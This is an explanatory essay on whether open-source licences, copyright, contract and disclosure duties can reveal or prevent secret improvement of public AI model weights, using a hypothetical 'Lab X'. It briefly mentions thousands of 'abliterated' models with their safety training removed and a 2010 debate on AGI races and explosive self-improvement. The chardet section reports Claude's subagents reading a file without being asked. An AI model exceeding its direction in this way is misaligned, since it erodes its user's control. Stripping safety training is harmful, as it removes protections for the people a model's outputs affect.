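# Open-source licences and disclosure rules as checks on dangerous AI development

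## How public AI code and secret improvements can combine

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and share a program or AI model on conditions that the licence sets out. Disclosure duties require people or organisations to tell the public, a regulator or another named party about something they are doing. Programmers first wrote open-source licences for ordinary software, and legislators have long required disclosure from companies that sell shares or medicines. Licences and disclosure duties have both attracted interest as checks on dangerous AI development because much of what goes into a capable AI system is now free to download. Anyone can take it, improve it in secret and end up with a more capable system than the public one. Licences, disclosure duties and the courts that enforce them might prevent this or at least reveal it.

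### Code, weights and licences

Source code, the text that programmers write, determines what ordinary software does. An AI model's code defines the structure of a neural network and the procedure for training it, but most of what the model can do comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Someone with the weights and the modest amount of code needed to run them can use the model at once and continue training it from where its developer stopped, whereas someone with only the code must repeat the training.

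"Open weights" are weights that anyone can download and run. People use "open source" more loosely. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models that also come with their training data and code. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model fully open if the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has approved its licence. Few models pass the stricter test. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The missing data recipes hardly matter for secret improvement, because the weights are enough.

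Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than that users keep the copyright and licence notices, and they allow closed derivatives. Sam Altman described this arrangement when OpenAI started, in an interview that Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces. He said OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, and "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that." Copyleft licences require anyone who passes on a modified version to do so under the same terms and with its source. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), does not require people to publish modified versions that they keep to themselves. Network copyleft licences also require that the source be offered to people who use the modified software over a network without receiving a copy.

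A disclosure duty usually comes from a statute, so it can bind a developer who built everything from scratch and never accepted anyone's licence.

### Why a public base makes secret work cheaper

Developers train a large model in two broad stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text to produce a base model. Post-training then shapes that base with examples, feedback and practice at particular tasks. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters used for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of training tokens. For a given model, computation is therefore proportional to D. If a developer pretrained a base on 15 trillion tokens, someone else could train it on another 15 billion using about a thousandth as much computation.

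The saving can be smaller if the newcomer relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and its weights are adjusted according to the results. Generating those attempts takes computation, which can become a major expense. But the newcomer still avoids paying for pretraining and for the data collection and failed experiments that came before it.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with much stronger coding and cybersecurity skills than GLM-5.2. Z.ai stated that the two models used the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). GLM-5.2 was already public under the MIT licence, but *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Z.ai held back the new weights while it finished safety work. For a time, a public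 base and a better private version existed side by side, and outsiders knew of the private one because Z.ai chose to announce it. An outsider would know less about the base than Z.ai, which built it.

Almost anyone can make small changes to a public model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" models, versions with their safety training removed, returns more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Improving the largest models takes far more hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running it, so anyone secretly improving a model of that size is more likely to be a company or a state than a hobbyist.

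The original developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that released models differ from open-source software in this respect. People with enough skill and computing power can train a released model further, without oversight, to add or strengthen dangerous capabilities, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

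### The argument in 2010

As early as 2010, commenters on an internet forum debated whether a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to match people across most kinds of thinking) should publish its source code. The opponent of publication first argued that while one group holds the code, that group alone decides whether the safety work is finished and the system can be switched on. Once the code is public, the opponent said, many groups make that decision separately, some after altering the system's goals, and the hastiest group switches it on first.

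A defender of open source replied that sharing evens out power. The danger to avoid, on this view, is a disreputable organisation that gains a lead and keeps it, and shared code makes such a lead harder to open up. The opponent answered that sharing gives this protection only if four conditions hold, and put a probability on each:

- AI systems never reach a point at which they improve themselves explosively (0.4).
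- Enforcement of sharing is good enough, against everyone, that no bad organisation combines open source with refinements it keeps secret (0.2).
- Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05).
- Nobody can make a system more powerful by accepting less certainty that its goals will stay fixed (0.5).

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They probably are not independent, since a balance of power looks easier to keep in a world without explosive self-improvement, but the joint probability cannot be higher than that of the least likely condition, 0.05. The four figures were one person's guesses, made without data, but they give a rough idea of how much a licence could do. Perfect enforcement of sharing would raise the second figure from 0.2 to 1 but the product only to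 0.01, so on the opponent's estimates, most of the danger came from things no licence could change.

The defender disagreed with most of the analysis but shared its pessimism about secrecy. The defender thought some organisations would certainly keep their source secret, so a 0.8 chance was too low. There would be a race whether or not anyone shared code, and open source still seemed more likely to leave power evenly spread. As evidence, the defender cited the software industry, where many of the worst abuses had come from proprietary vendors. If the people in charge of an open project behave badly, others can fork it by taking the code and continuing without them.

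The opponent had two objections to this. First, organisations inclined to abuse do not open their source, so the good record of open projects may mostly reflect who chooses openness. Second, a fork gives people good software of their own but does not stop someone else from running software that harms them. The defender pointed to LibreOffice, whose developers had just forked an office suite because they feared what its new custodian, Oracle, would do to users. The defender added that having a good AI of one's own is a kind of protection, because it helps people build defences and anticipate attacks. People without such software have very little protection against a secret system on someone else's server.

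The LibreOffice example is a fair answer to concerns about abusive managers of a public project. It applies less well to a private refinement, meaning an improvement to public code or weights that its maker keeps secret, because other people can't fork a version they have never seen. The point about defence is stronger, but it depends on how far the public version lags behind the secret one.

OpenAI's founders considered a similar problem a few years later. Asked in the 2015 interview about a "Dr. Evil" who picks up OpenAI's work, Altman answered that most people are good and that together they can contain the bad. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, was less sure. In an email that Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes, he warned that if AI improves very suddenly and safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones, open-sourcing everything makes things easy for "someone unscrupulous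 with access to overwhelming amount of hardware".

### How far open weights trail closed models

Researchers can measure the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. That gap shows how good a starting point a downloader gets. Nobody can tell how far ahead a system is if they do not know it exists.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open model's score on a composite index with the first day a publicly available closed model matched that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind on the day their weights came out.

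The gap between open and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months across all capabilities in May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, instead found a smaller gap in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which matched a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 model on cyber. The figure therefore depends on the tests. The gap may also grow as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American developers get better at stopping rivals from training on their models'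 outputs. One estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is that it could reach as much as nine months.

All these measurements compare one public model with another. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The indices would not include a private refinement of open weights either. The maker of such a refinement needs only some improvement to get ahead of the public version, but has to make up a gap of roughly three to seven months to overtake the best closed models.

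Models that are half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, made open weights a political dispute. The Trump administration weighed action that included sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. In *Open letters about AI development*,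 Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories as of 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint company letter, argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. The companies also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that outside researchers can find faults a closed developer might miss. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They also praised open weights for letting organisations own the value they create through specialised capabilities and "self-improving models". That is a respectable commercial aim, but it technically involves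 refining models in private, so a rule against dangerous secret improvement will also burden legitimate work unless it can distinguish between them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He replied that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years to build. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His greatest concern was authoritarian governments. He thought open weights were irrelevant to that threat, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state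 trains in secret for its own military and security services. The tests he proposed would take place before release, so they would not catch a model that the state never releases.

Critics suspected self-interest, and some, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, argued that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, during tests of a new model. Both sides have commercial motives, since many of the letter's signatories profit when good models are free. Sanfilippo's argument does not depend on anyone's motives and, like Amodei's, directs attention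 to systems that the public cannot see.

### Lab X

An invented developer, Lab X, makes the problem concrete. Lab X downloads a public model's weights, trains them further on its own computers and gets a markedly more capable derivative model, which is the general name for a model that someone makes by altering another's weights. It tells nobody. It can then do one of three things:

- (i) use the model only inside its own organisation, for research, say, or for writing software or breaking into other people's systems;
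- (ii) sell access to the model over the internet while keeping the weights;
- (iii) release the weights for others to download.

The training run and the licence on the original weights are the same in each case, but how much outsiders can learn differs. If Lab X releases the weights, anyone can examine them, even if Lab X lies about where they came from. If it sells access to the model, customers can send it questions and study the answers, but they never get a copy. If it uses the model only internally, which is called internal deployment, outsiders may have nothing to examine.

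Any control on Lab X needs four things. The first is a legal basis, either a right that the original developer holds and can attach conditions to, or a statute that applies to Lab X regardless of what it agreed to. The second is a trigger, the act that brings the obligation into force. The trigger must cover what Lab X actually does, and a duty that begins when someone distributes copies does not cover internal use. The third is a way to detect breaches, without which Lab X can ignore the rule at little risk. The fourth is a remedy that arrives in time. Public open models reach the level of the closed frontier within about three to seven months, so a judgment two years after the training run may concern a model no more capable than those anyone can download, and Lab X will already have done whatever it meant to do with its lead.

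## Finding a legal right that can carry conditions

A licence binds people when it gives them a permission they need. Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, chiefly to copy, adapt and distribute it, and anyone who does so without permission infringes. The owner can attach conditions to that permission, for example that people who change a program publish their changes. Anyone who ignores the conditions has no permission, and the owner can sue them for infringement. If nobody holds an exclusive right, people can copy the work without accepting the licence. A developer who wants a licence to bind an AI lab must therefore own a right in whatever the lab downloads.

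### Conditions and promises

The leading American case concerns DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips inside model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen ran the volunteer project that wrote it and gave it away under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program and admitted that it contained parts of DecoderPro. The copied files lacked the authors' names, the copyright notices, a pointer to the licence, the original source and a description of the changes, all of which the licence required. Jacobsen asked for an injunction, but the trial court refused. It read the licence as broad enough to let Katzer copy the files even without the notices, and thought he had at most broken a promise.

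In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected this reading on appeal. A condition limits the permission itself, so a person who copies without meeting it infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, so a person who breaks it breaches a contract but still has the permission. The Artistic License let people copy and modify the files "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those words usually create a condition.

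The difference matters because contract and copyright law offer different remedies. Contract law mainly compensates for financial loss, and both sides admitted at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate any loss on free software. A copyright owner can also ask a court to order the copying to stop. The Federal Circuit recognised that someone who gives software away can still have an economic interest to protect, since an owner who can see what others changed learns from their work and attracts collaborators. It held that requiring users to disclose their changes deserves as much legal recognition as charging them a fee.

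An author cannot count on every court to read a term as a condition. According to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, earlier courts had treated requirements to pay royalties or credit an author as mere covenants, and New York law presumes that a term is a covenant. A condition must also relate to something the copyright owner controls, such as copying or adaptation. Jacobsen's victory was also slow. In January 2009 the trial court again refused a preliminary injunction, for lack of evidence of specific harm. The parties settled in February 2010, almost four years after the suit began, for $100,000 and a permanent injunction.

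The Artistic License required people who changed a file to mark in it how and when they had changed it. They also had to choose one of several further steps, such as using the modified program only within their own organisation. Katzer's company could therefore have kept its version in-house, as long as it marked its changes in the files. Lab X could do the same with a model it uses only internally. This gap comes from the wording of the licence. Copyright covers copying and adapting a work in private as well as in public, so an owner can in principle attach conditions to private changes.

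### Code that people write

Copyright protects code written by people, including both source code and object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler produces from the source for a machine to run. A developer can therefore attach conditions to the programs it releases with a model.

This gives the developer less control than it might appear. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a study of American law, point out that the software needed to run a released model is simple and that many programs can load the same weights, so a user who dislikes one program's terms can switch to another. If a developer made its weights incompatible with other software, people would work out the format and write compatible software. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of another company's programming interface was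 fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission.

Training code is more useful to someone who wants to improve a model, and its owner would have a good claim against a lab that copied it in breach of the licence. But copyright protects the code only if it has a human author. The US Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would not register material whose expressive elements were determined by a machine, even if a person wrote the prompt. As developers write more of their code with AI, the share they can attach conditions to may shrink.

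### Weights

Lab X mainly wants the weights, and copyright is much weaker for weights. Henderson and Lemley think American law probably does not protect weights in most cases.

Henderson and Lemley's argument begins with authorship. The Copyright Office's guidance requires a human to have had creative control over a work and to have formed its expressive elements. People choose a model's training data and methods, but the training algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers that make up its weights. The Office compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which does not make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's influence over its model's weights is at least as indirect.

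American copyright excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however it is described or embodied, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of programs. Model weights are a set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs, so even if a court found that they had a human author, it could still find that they are purely functional and express nothing.

Copyright protects object code, which is also functional and unreadable to people, so one could argue that it should protect model weights too. In the cases about functional elements, the defendants had usually copied an interface or some other part of a program, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file exactly. Henderson and Lemley answer that copyright protects object code because a compiler translates it from expressive source code written by a programmer, whose expression survives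 in the result. Weights are not translated from human-written text in the same way.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), a paper about extending copyleft's aims to AI, helps to explain the difference. Copyleft assumes that someone with the source code can rebuild the program. A model's behaviour depends on the training code, data, settings, random numbers drawn during training, software tools and hardware, so someone with only the training code cannot reconstruct the weights. Better record-keeping can make some training runs repeatable, but it would not make the weights something a person wrote.

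A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of the training data. American law protects an original selection or arrangement of material, even if someone else owns the items. In *Feist* (1991), a case about telephone listings, the Supreme Court required at least a little creativity. Scraping everything available probably does not meet that standard, but careful filtering might. The developer would then have copyright in the dataset, but the weights would rarely resemble the dataset closely enough for copying them to infringe that copyright.

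### The best case for protecting weights

The case for copyright is strongest when training is considered as a whole. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light, even though a machine had recorded the image. By the same reasoning, a developer who selects data, writes examples of good answers and shapes a model's character makes creative choices that training records. Copyright requires only a little creativity, and the developer may also reject many training runs before choosing one to release.

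This comparison has a weakness, because a viewer can see the photographer's choices in the photograph. The developer's choices show up only when someone runs the model, as behaviour that a court could easily classify as function. The object-code comparison is open to a similar objection. Human expression must carry over into the weights, even if the code and data are described as the source and training as the compiler. The cost of training does not support a copyright claim either, because *Feist* ruled out copyright based on effort alone.

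Some foreign laws have looser requirements for authorship. Britain's copyright act, as passed in 1988, treats the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. That description fits a model developer quite well, though a court would have to accept that a file of weights is the kind of work the act covers. In 2024, the government consulted on repealing the provision.

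The European Union's database right is a poor fit for model weights, although unlike copyright it requires no creativity. It lets people who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of them. But EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice also held that money spent creating data does not count towards the required investment. A developer could argue that training extracts patterns already present in the data, but training looks more like creation. The right is also largely reserved for makers based in the EU, so it would not help most of the American and Chinese companies that release leading models. It is a better fit for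 training datasets, which developers of open-weight models usually don't publish.

In 2023, Meta asserted copyright in its early Llama weights by sending takedown notices to sites that hosted leaked copies. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a model's responsible-use terms, so judges had not tested these theories.

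The uncertainty makes little practical difference for a model released under MIT or Apache 2.0, since the developer wanted people to use the weights freely, but it is a serious problem for a developer who wants Lab X to disclose its improvements.

### Contract as a fallback

A developer without copyright can still require people to agree to a contract before they download. American courts usually enforce terms that users accept by clicking a button, but they are less willing to enforce terms that appear only behind a link on a site. Meta and Stability AI, an image-model company, ask people to accept terms before downloading from their official pages, so they can get the clear agreement that courts look for.

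The first weakness is that a contract binds only the people who made it, whereas copyright applies to everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner. Suppose a student accepts a developer's terms, downloads the weights and uploads them elsewhere without the terms. If Lab X downloads that copy, it has not agreed to the terms. The developer may have a claim against the student, but Lab X is the one with the dangerous model. People regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. The developer can hardly object to the sharing itself, because an open-weight licence permits people to pass the model on.

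The developer can require each recipient to bind the next one, but this fails if even one recipient doesn't do so. Courts sometimes let restrictions pass to later holders along with a particular piece of property or software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help a developer who owns nothing that a restriction could attach to.

The second weakness is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Preemption can defeat a contract claim even if copyright does not protect the material, because Congress left some material unprotected so that people could use it freely. Most courts ask whether the contract claim contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

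Courts disagree about whether a user's agreement is enough to supply that element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a mass-market licence that forbade commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, affects only its parties. Many courts follow it. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim amounted to control over copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge went further and found that a platform's standard terms could not create a private copyright system over its users' public posts. The judge distinguished such terms from a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated.

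The outcome therefore depends partly on what the term requires. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most vulnerable, because they restrict copying and derivative works. They think limits on harmful uses are more likely to be upheld, because these serve purposes outside copyright, such as public safety or privacy. By that reasoning, a term requiring Lab X to publish its derivative model is somewhat vulnerable, because it controls what people may make from the original. A requirement to run a safety test or notify a regulator might do better.

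A developer could reduce both problems by giving the weights only to organisations that sign a negotiated agreement and promise not to pass them on, but then the weights would no longer be open. Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, rather than private terms, should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

### Trade secrets and patents

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that publishes its weights loses this protection for them. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, so a developer usually cannot stop people from studying a product to work out how it functions.

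Lab X, by contrast, can use trade secret law. If it keeps its improved weights secret, it can sue an employee who takes them or a rival that steals them, even though it built them from a public model. The law then protects Lab X's private improvements better than the public model.

A developer that files in time can patent a new training method or model design and still publish the details. The patent covers even private use, and it applies to people who never copied anything or signed a contract. In theory, the owner could license a method on condition that users disclose the models they make with it. But the owner has to show that the method is new and not obvious, and American courts reject patents on abstract ideas. A patent on a method does not cover the trained numbers as such, Lab X may be able to use a different method, and the owner may never learn what Lab X did. Open licences also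 often give away the patent right, as Apache 2.0 does with its express patent licence.

### Works inside the weights

Writers, musicians and programmers have a different route to control over a model, because they own copyright in the works that developers train it on. If the weights contain copies of those works, anyone who copies the weights may need the copyright owners' permission, even if the developer has no copyright in the weights.

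A court in Munich accepted the first part of this argument in November 2025. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German songwriters. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court found the lyrics in the parameters of two models and ruled out chance as an explanation for the similarity of the outputs. The court held that it made no difference that the lyrics were stored only as probability values. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covered copies made to assemble a training set, but not works that remained in the model.

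The same court took a similar view of music in July 2026. Suno, an American company, had trained its song generator on recordings that included six well-known works. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the court found reproducible copies of the works in versions of the model stored on German servers. The court held Suno responsible for the outputs because GEMA's prompts supplied only lyrics, a title and a style, even though GEMA had sometimes entered prompts more than 100 times. It also did its own analysis of American fair use and found that the training in the United States infringed copyright. The court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a German rule that only collecting societies can use.

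The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over an image generator. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights contained learned patterns and did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

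The factual difference may explain some of the disagreement. GEMA showed that simple prompts retrieved particular songs. A model could memorise a famous song that appears thousands of times in its data, yet retain no recoverable trace of an ordinary photograph. But the courts also reasoned differently about what a copy is. Higher courts may revise both answers. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's appeal was pending in Munich, and Suno could still appeal. The EU's Court of Justice was also considering *Like Company*, a Hungarian case about whether training a language model counts as reproduction.

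The Munich approach would give some authors considerable power over developers like Lab X. A songwriter whose work survives in a model's weights could object to every copy of the weights made in Germany, including one made by someone who had no dealings with the original developer. The songwriter could instead allow training under certain conditions, and might require those conditions to apply to anyone who later obtains the weights. Programmers have considered using copyleft code for the same purpose. But the author first has to show that the work is in the model, which usually means extracting it with prompts. Outsiders cannot prompt a system that Lab X uses only internally, and further training may have erased the work. Even without these obstacles, most people's contributions are unlikely to be recoverable.

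On the London view, someone who downloads the weights does not copy the author's work, so the author has nothing to license to that person. Any conditions have to bind the developer that copies the work for training, in a country where that copying requires permission. In two American cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges found that training was fair use where the authors had not shown that outputs closely reproduced their works or harmed their market. Where that reasoning applies, a developer can ignore an author's conditions because it does not need the author's permission.

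In the EU, authors can opt out of most commercial text and data mining of their work, and could then permit it on conditions. The opt-out has to be machine-readable. According to Reed Smith, the Hamburg Court of Appeals held in December 2025 that an author's opt-out would not necessarily be machine-readable enough to count.

None of these rulings gives a developer copyright in its own weights. A developer could train a model to memorise text the developer owns, then claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this, because they would be making the same argument that authors use against them in court.

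### Rewriting protected code

Even a valid copyright protects only the way an author expresses an idea, so other people may write a different program that does the same thing. This mattered less when a rewrite took years, but AI has made rewriting much faster and easier.

In March 2026 Dan Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim had published the first version in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla, under the LGPL. This licence is less strict than the GPL but still requires people who distribute modified versions of a library to keep the same licence. Blanchard, who had maintained chardet since 2012, wanted a permissive licence so that it could be included in Python's standard library. He used Anthropic's AI system Claude to rewrite the library in five days and released the result under the MIT licence.

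Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the old code builds the new program. Blanchard, however, had worked on the old code for more than a decade. Pilgrim wrote that adding "a fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional rights (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

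Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way of producing independent code and that the result should decide the matter. He ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores names and formatting. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, he reports an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 and a maximum of 1.30%. The maximum is more informative, because even an ordinary update can have a low average. Version 6.0.0 was an ordinary update of 5.2.0, and the similarity between those two averaged only 3.30% but reached a maximum of 80.05%. The low maximum for 7.0.0 is good evidence that it does not repeat the old text.

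Low similarity is weaker evidence that the new version was not derived from the old one. Corbet notes that if an AI translated chardet into another programming language, a similarity checker would find little in common, but most people would still call the translation a derived work. Copyright can cover a program's structure as well as its exact lines. Blanchard answers that the structure changed too, from a hierarchy of detectors running in parallel to a sequence of 12 stages.

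Blanchard concedes that the process was not clean. Claude's training data included chardet, and it could describe much of the old design from memory, with some mistakes. Blanchard had told it not to use LGPL code, but later directed it to several old files that were largely his own work. Separately, Claude's subagents, helper processes it starts for smaller tasks, read the full 567-line file at the centre of the old detector without being asked. Blanchard had written 510 of those lines. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days before this, so direct copying from that file into the engine is implausible, but Claude may still have drawn on what it learned in training.

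Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to carry that licence. He observed that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression surviving from the earlier versions (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is probably the strongest point on Blanchard's side, since Pilgrim would need such material to win an ordinary infringement case. But Fontana was giving his own opinion, and Hatta reported in June that nobody had taken the dispute to court. No judge has decided whether the new library is a derivative work, or whether an AI that trained on the old code can write an independent replacement. It is also unclear how much of the new code has a human author and so has any copyright to license.

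Hatta argues that copyleft always depended on rewriting being more expensive than complying, and that small libraries have already lost that protection while very large systems keep some of it for now. Some programmers have responded by tightening their terms. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on recent Apple computers, decided to move from the MIT licence to the GPL after noticing AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL gives Asahi's developers a stronger claim against people who copy the code, but it cannot stop someone from independently writing code that does the same job.

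Lab X could have an AI write a replacement for a public project's training code, as Blanchard did with chardet. For weights, the nearest equivalent is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers. The new model has its own weights, and American law probably gives the original developer no copyright in the answers. Ordinary further training, by contrast, requires Lab X to copy the original weights first. If a court recognised copyright in weights, the copyright could apply to that first copy, however much the weights changed afterwards.

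## Writing a licence that reaches private modifications

A developer that holds a right in its code or weights still has to decide which of Lab X's acts trigger the licence's duties.

### Copies that leave the organisation

The main duties in the GPL, which is published by the American non-profit Free Software Foundation (FSF), apply to people who give copies to others. The FSF coined two terms for version 3. To "propagate" a program is to do anything with it that would infringe copyright without permission, apart from running it or modifying a private copy. To "convey" it is to propagate it in a way that lets other parties make or receive copies. Only people who convey a program must supply its source. People may "make, run and propagate covered works that you do not convey, without conditions". Mitchell (2018), a lawyer who surveyed the wording in *Private Changes in Free Software Copyleft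 Licenses*, could think of no licence that comes closer to declaring a right to private changes.

The FSF confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses* that an organisation can modify a GPL program and use its version internally without releasing it. Outsiders who learn that the version exists cannot demand a copy. A contractor can develop changes for a client and agree to keep them secret until the client consents. GPLv3 also lets a company give the program to outside firms to modify or run exclusively on the company's behalf, as long as they work under its control and agree not to copy its material for anyone else. Lab X could therefore train and run a model on rented computers without having to release its changes to anyone.

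Even when Lab X conveys a copy, the GPL does not require it to publish anything. Lab X must give the source to whoever receives the program and let them pass it on, but they can keep it private. The FSF expects that a client who commissioned secret changes will probably keep them private. If Lab X supplied its model to a single intelligence agency, it could comply by giving the agency the source too.

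GPLv2 is less clear because it uses "distribute" without defining it. Mitchell points out that people naturally speak of distributing a program within a company. The US Copyright Act often adds "to the public" after the word, which suggests that distribution can also be private. On that reading, employees who receive a modified program are entitled to its source and may release it under the GPL, though doing so might breach their duty of confidentiality. The FSF takes the opposite view.

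One GPLv2 duty does seem to apply before distribution. People who modify files must mark them with a notice of the change and its date. Mitchell sees some use in this, since a private version may later leak or spread by accident. But Mitchell also notes that anyone who could enforce the duty is very unlikely to learn of a breach, which is a problem for every duty triggered by private activity.

### Users on a network

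A company that runs a modified GPL program on its own servers can keep its changes private, however many customers use the program. The FSF responded with a network copyleft licence, the *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (2007), or AGPL. It is almost identical to GPLv3, but section 13 adds a condition that anyone who modifies the program must offer the modified version's source, free of charge, to all users who interact with it over a network.

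If Lab X sold access to a modified AGPL program, section 13 of the licence would apply. Lab X would have to offer the source to its users, not the public. With many customers the difference is small, because any of them could publish the source.

Internal use is harder to classify. If Lab X's employees reach the program over an office network, they are arguably remote users, and section 13 has no exception for staff. Lab X would then have to offer the source to those employees, but nobody outside the lab would have a claim to it. The employees could in principle publish the source, although the confidentiality terms in their contracts would discourage them.

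The Open Software License 3.0 avoids part of this uncertainty. It treats any use by "anyone other than You" as distribution, including use over a network. Its definition of "You" includes every company under common control, so Lab X could share a modified program with its parent and subsidiaries without triggering the duty. Mitchell did not know how the licence would apply to other private changes and planned to ask its author.

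### Licences that demanded publication

A few licences went further and required people to publish changes that they never distributed. Apple released the first version of the Apple Public Source License in March 1999, for parts of its operating system (Apple, 1999). In the early versions, clause 2.2 required anyone who modified the code to publish their changes and register them with Apple, even if they used them only internally. Richard Stallman, the founder of the FSF, complained that the requirement covered changes a programmer made solely for personal use, according to The Register's *Apple upgrades open source-style licence* (2001).

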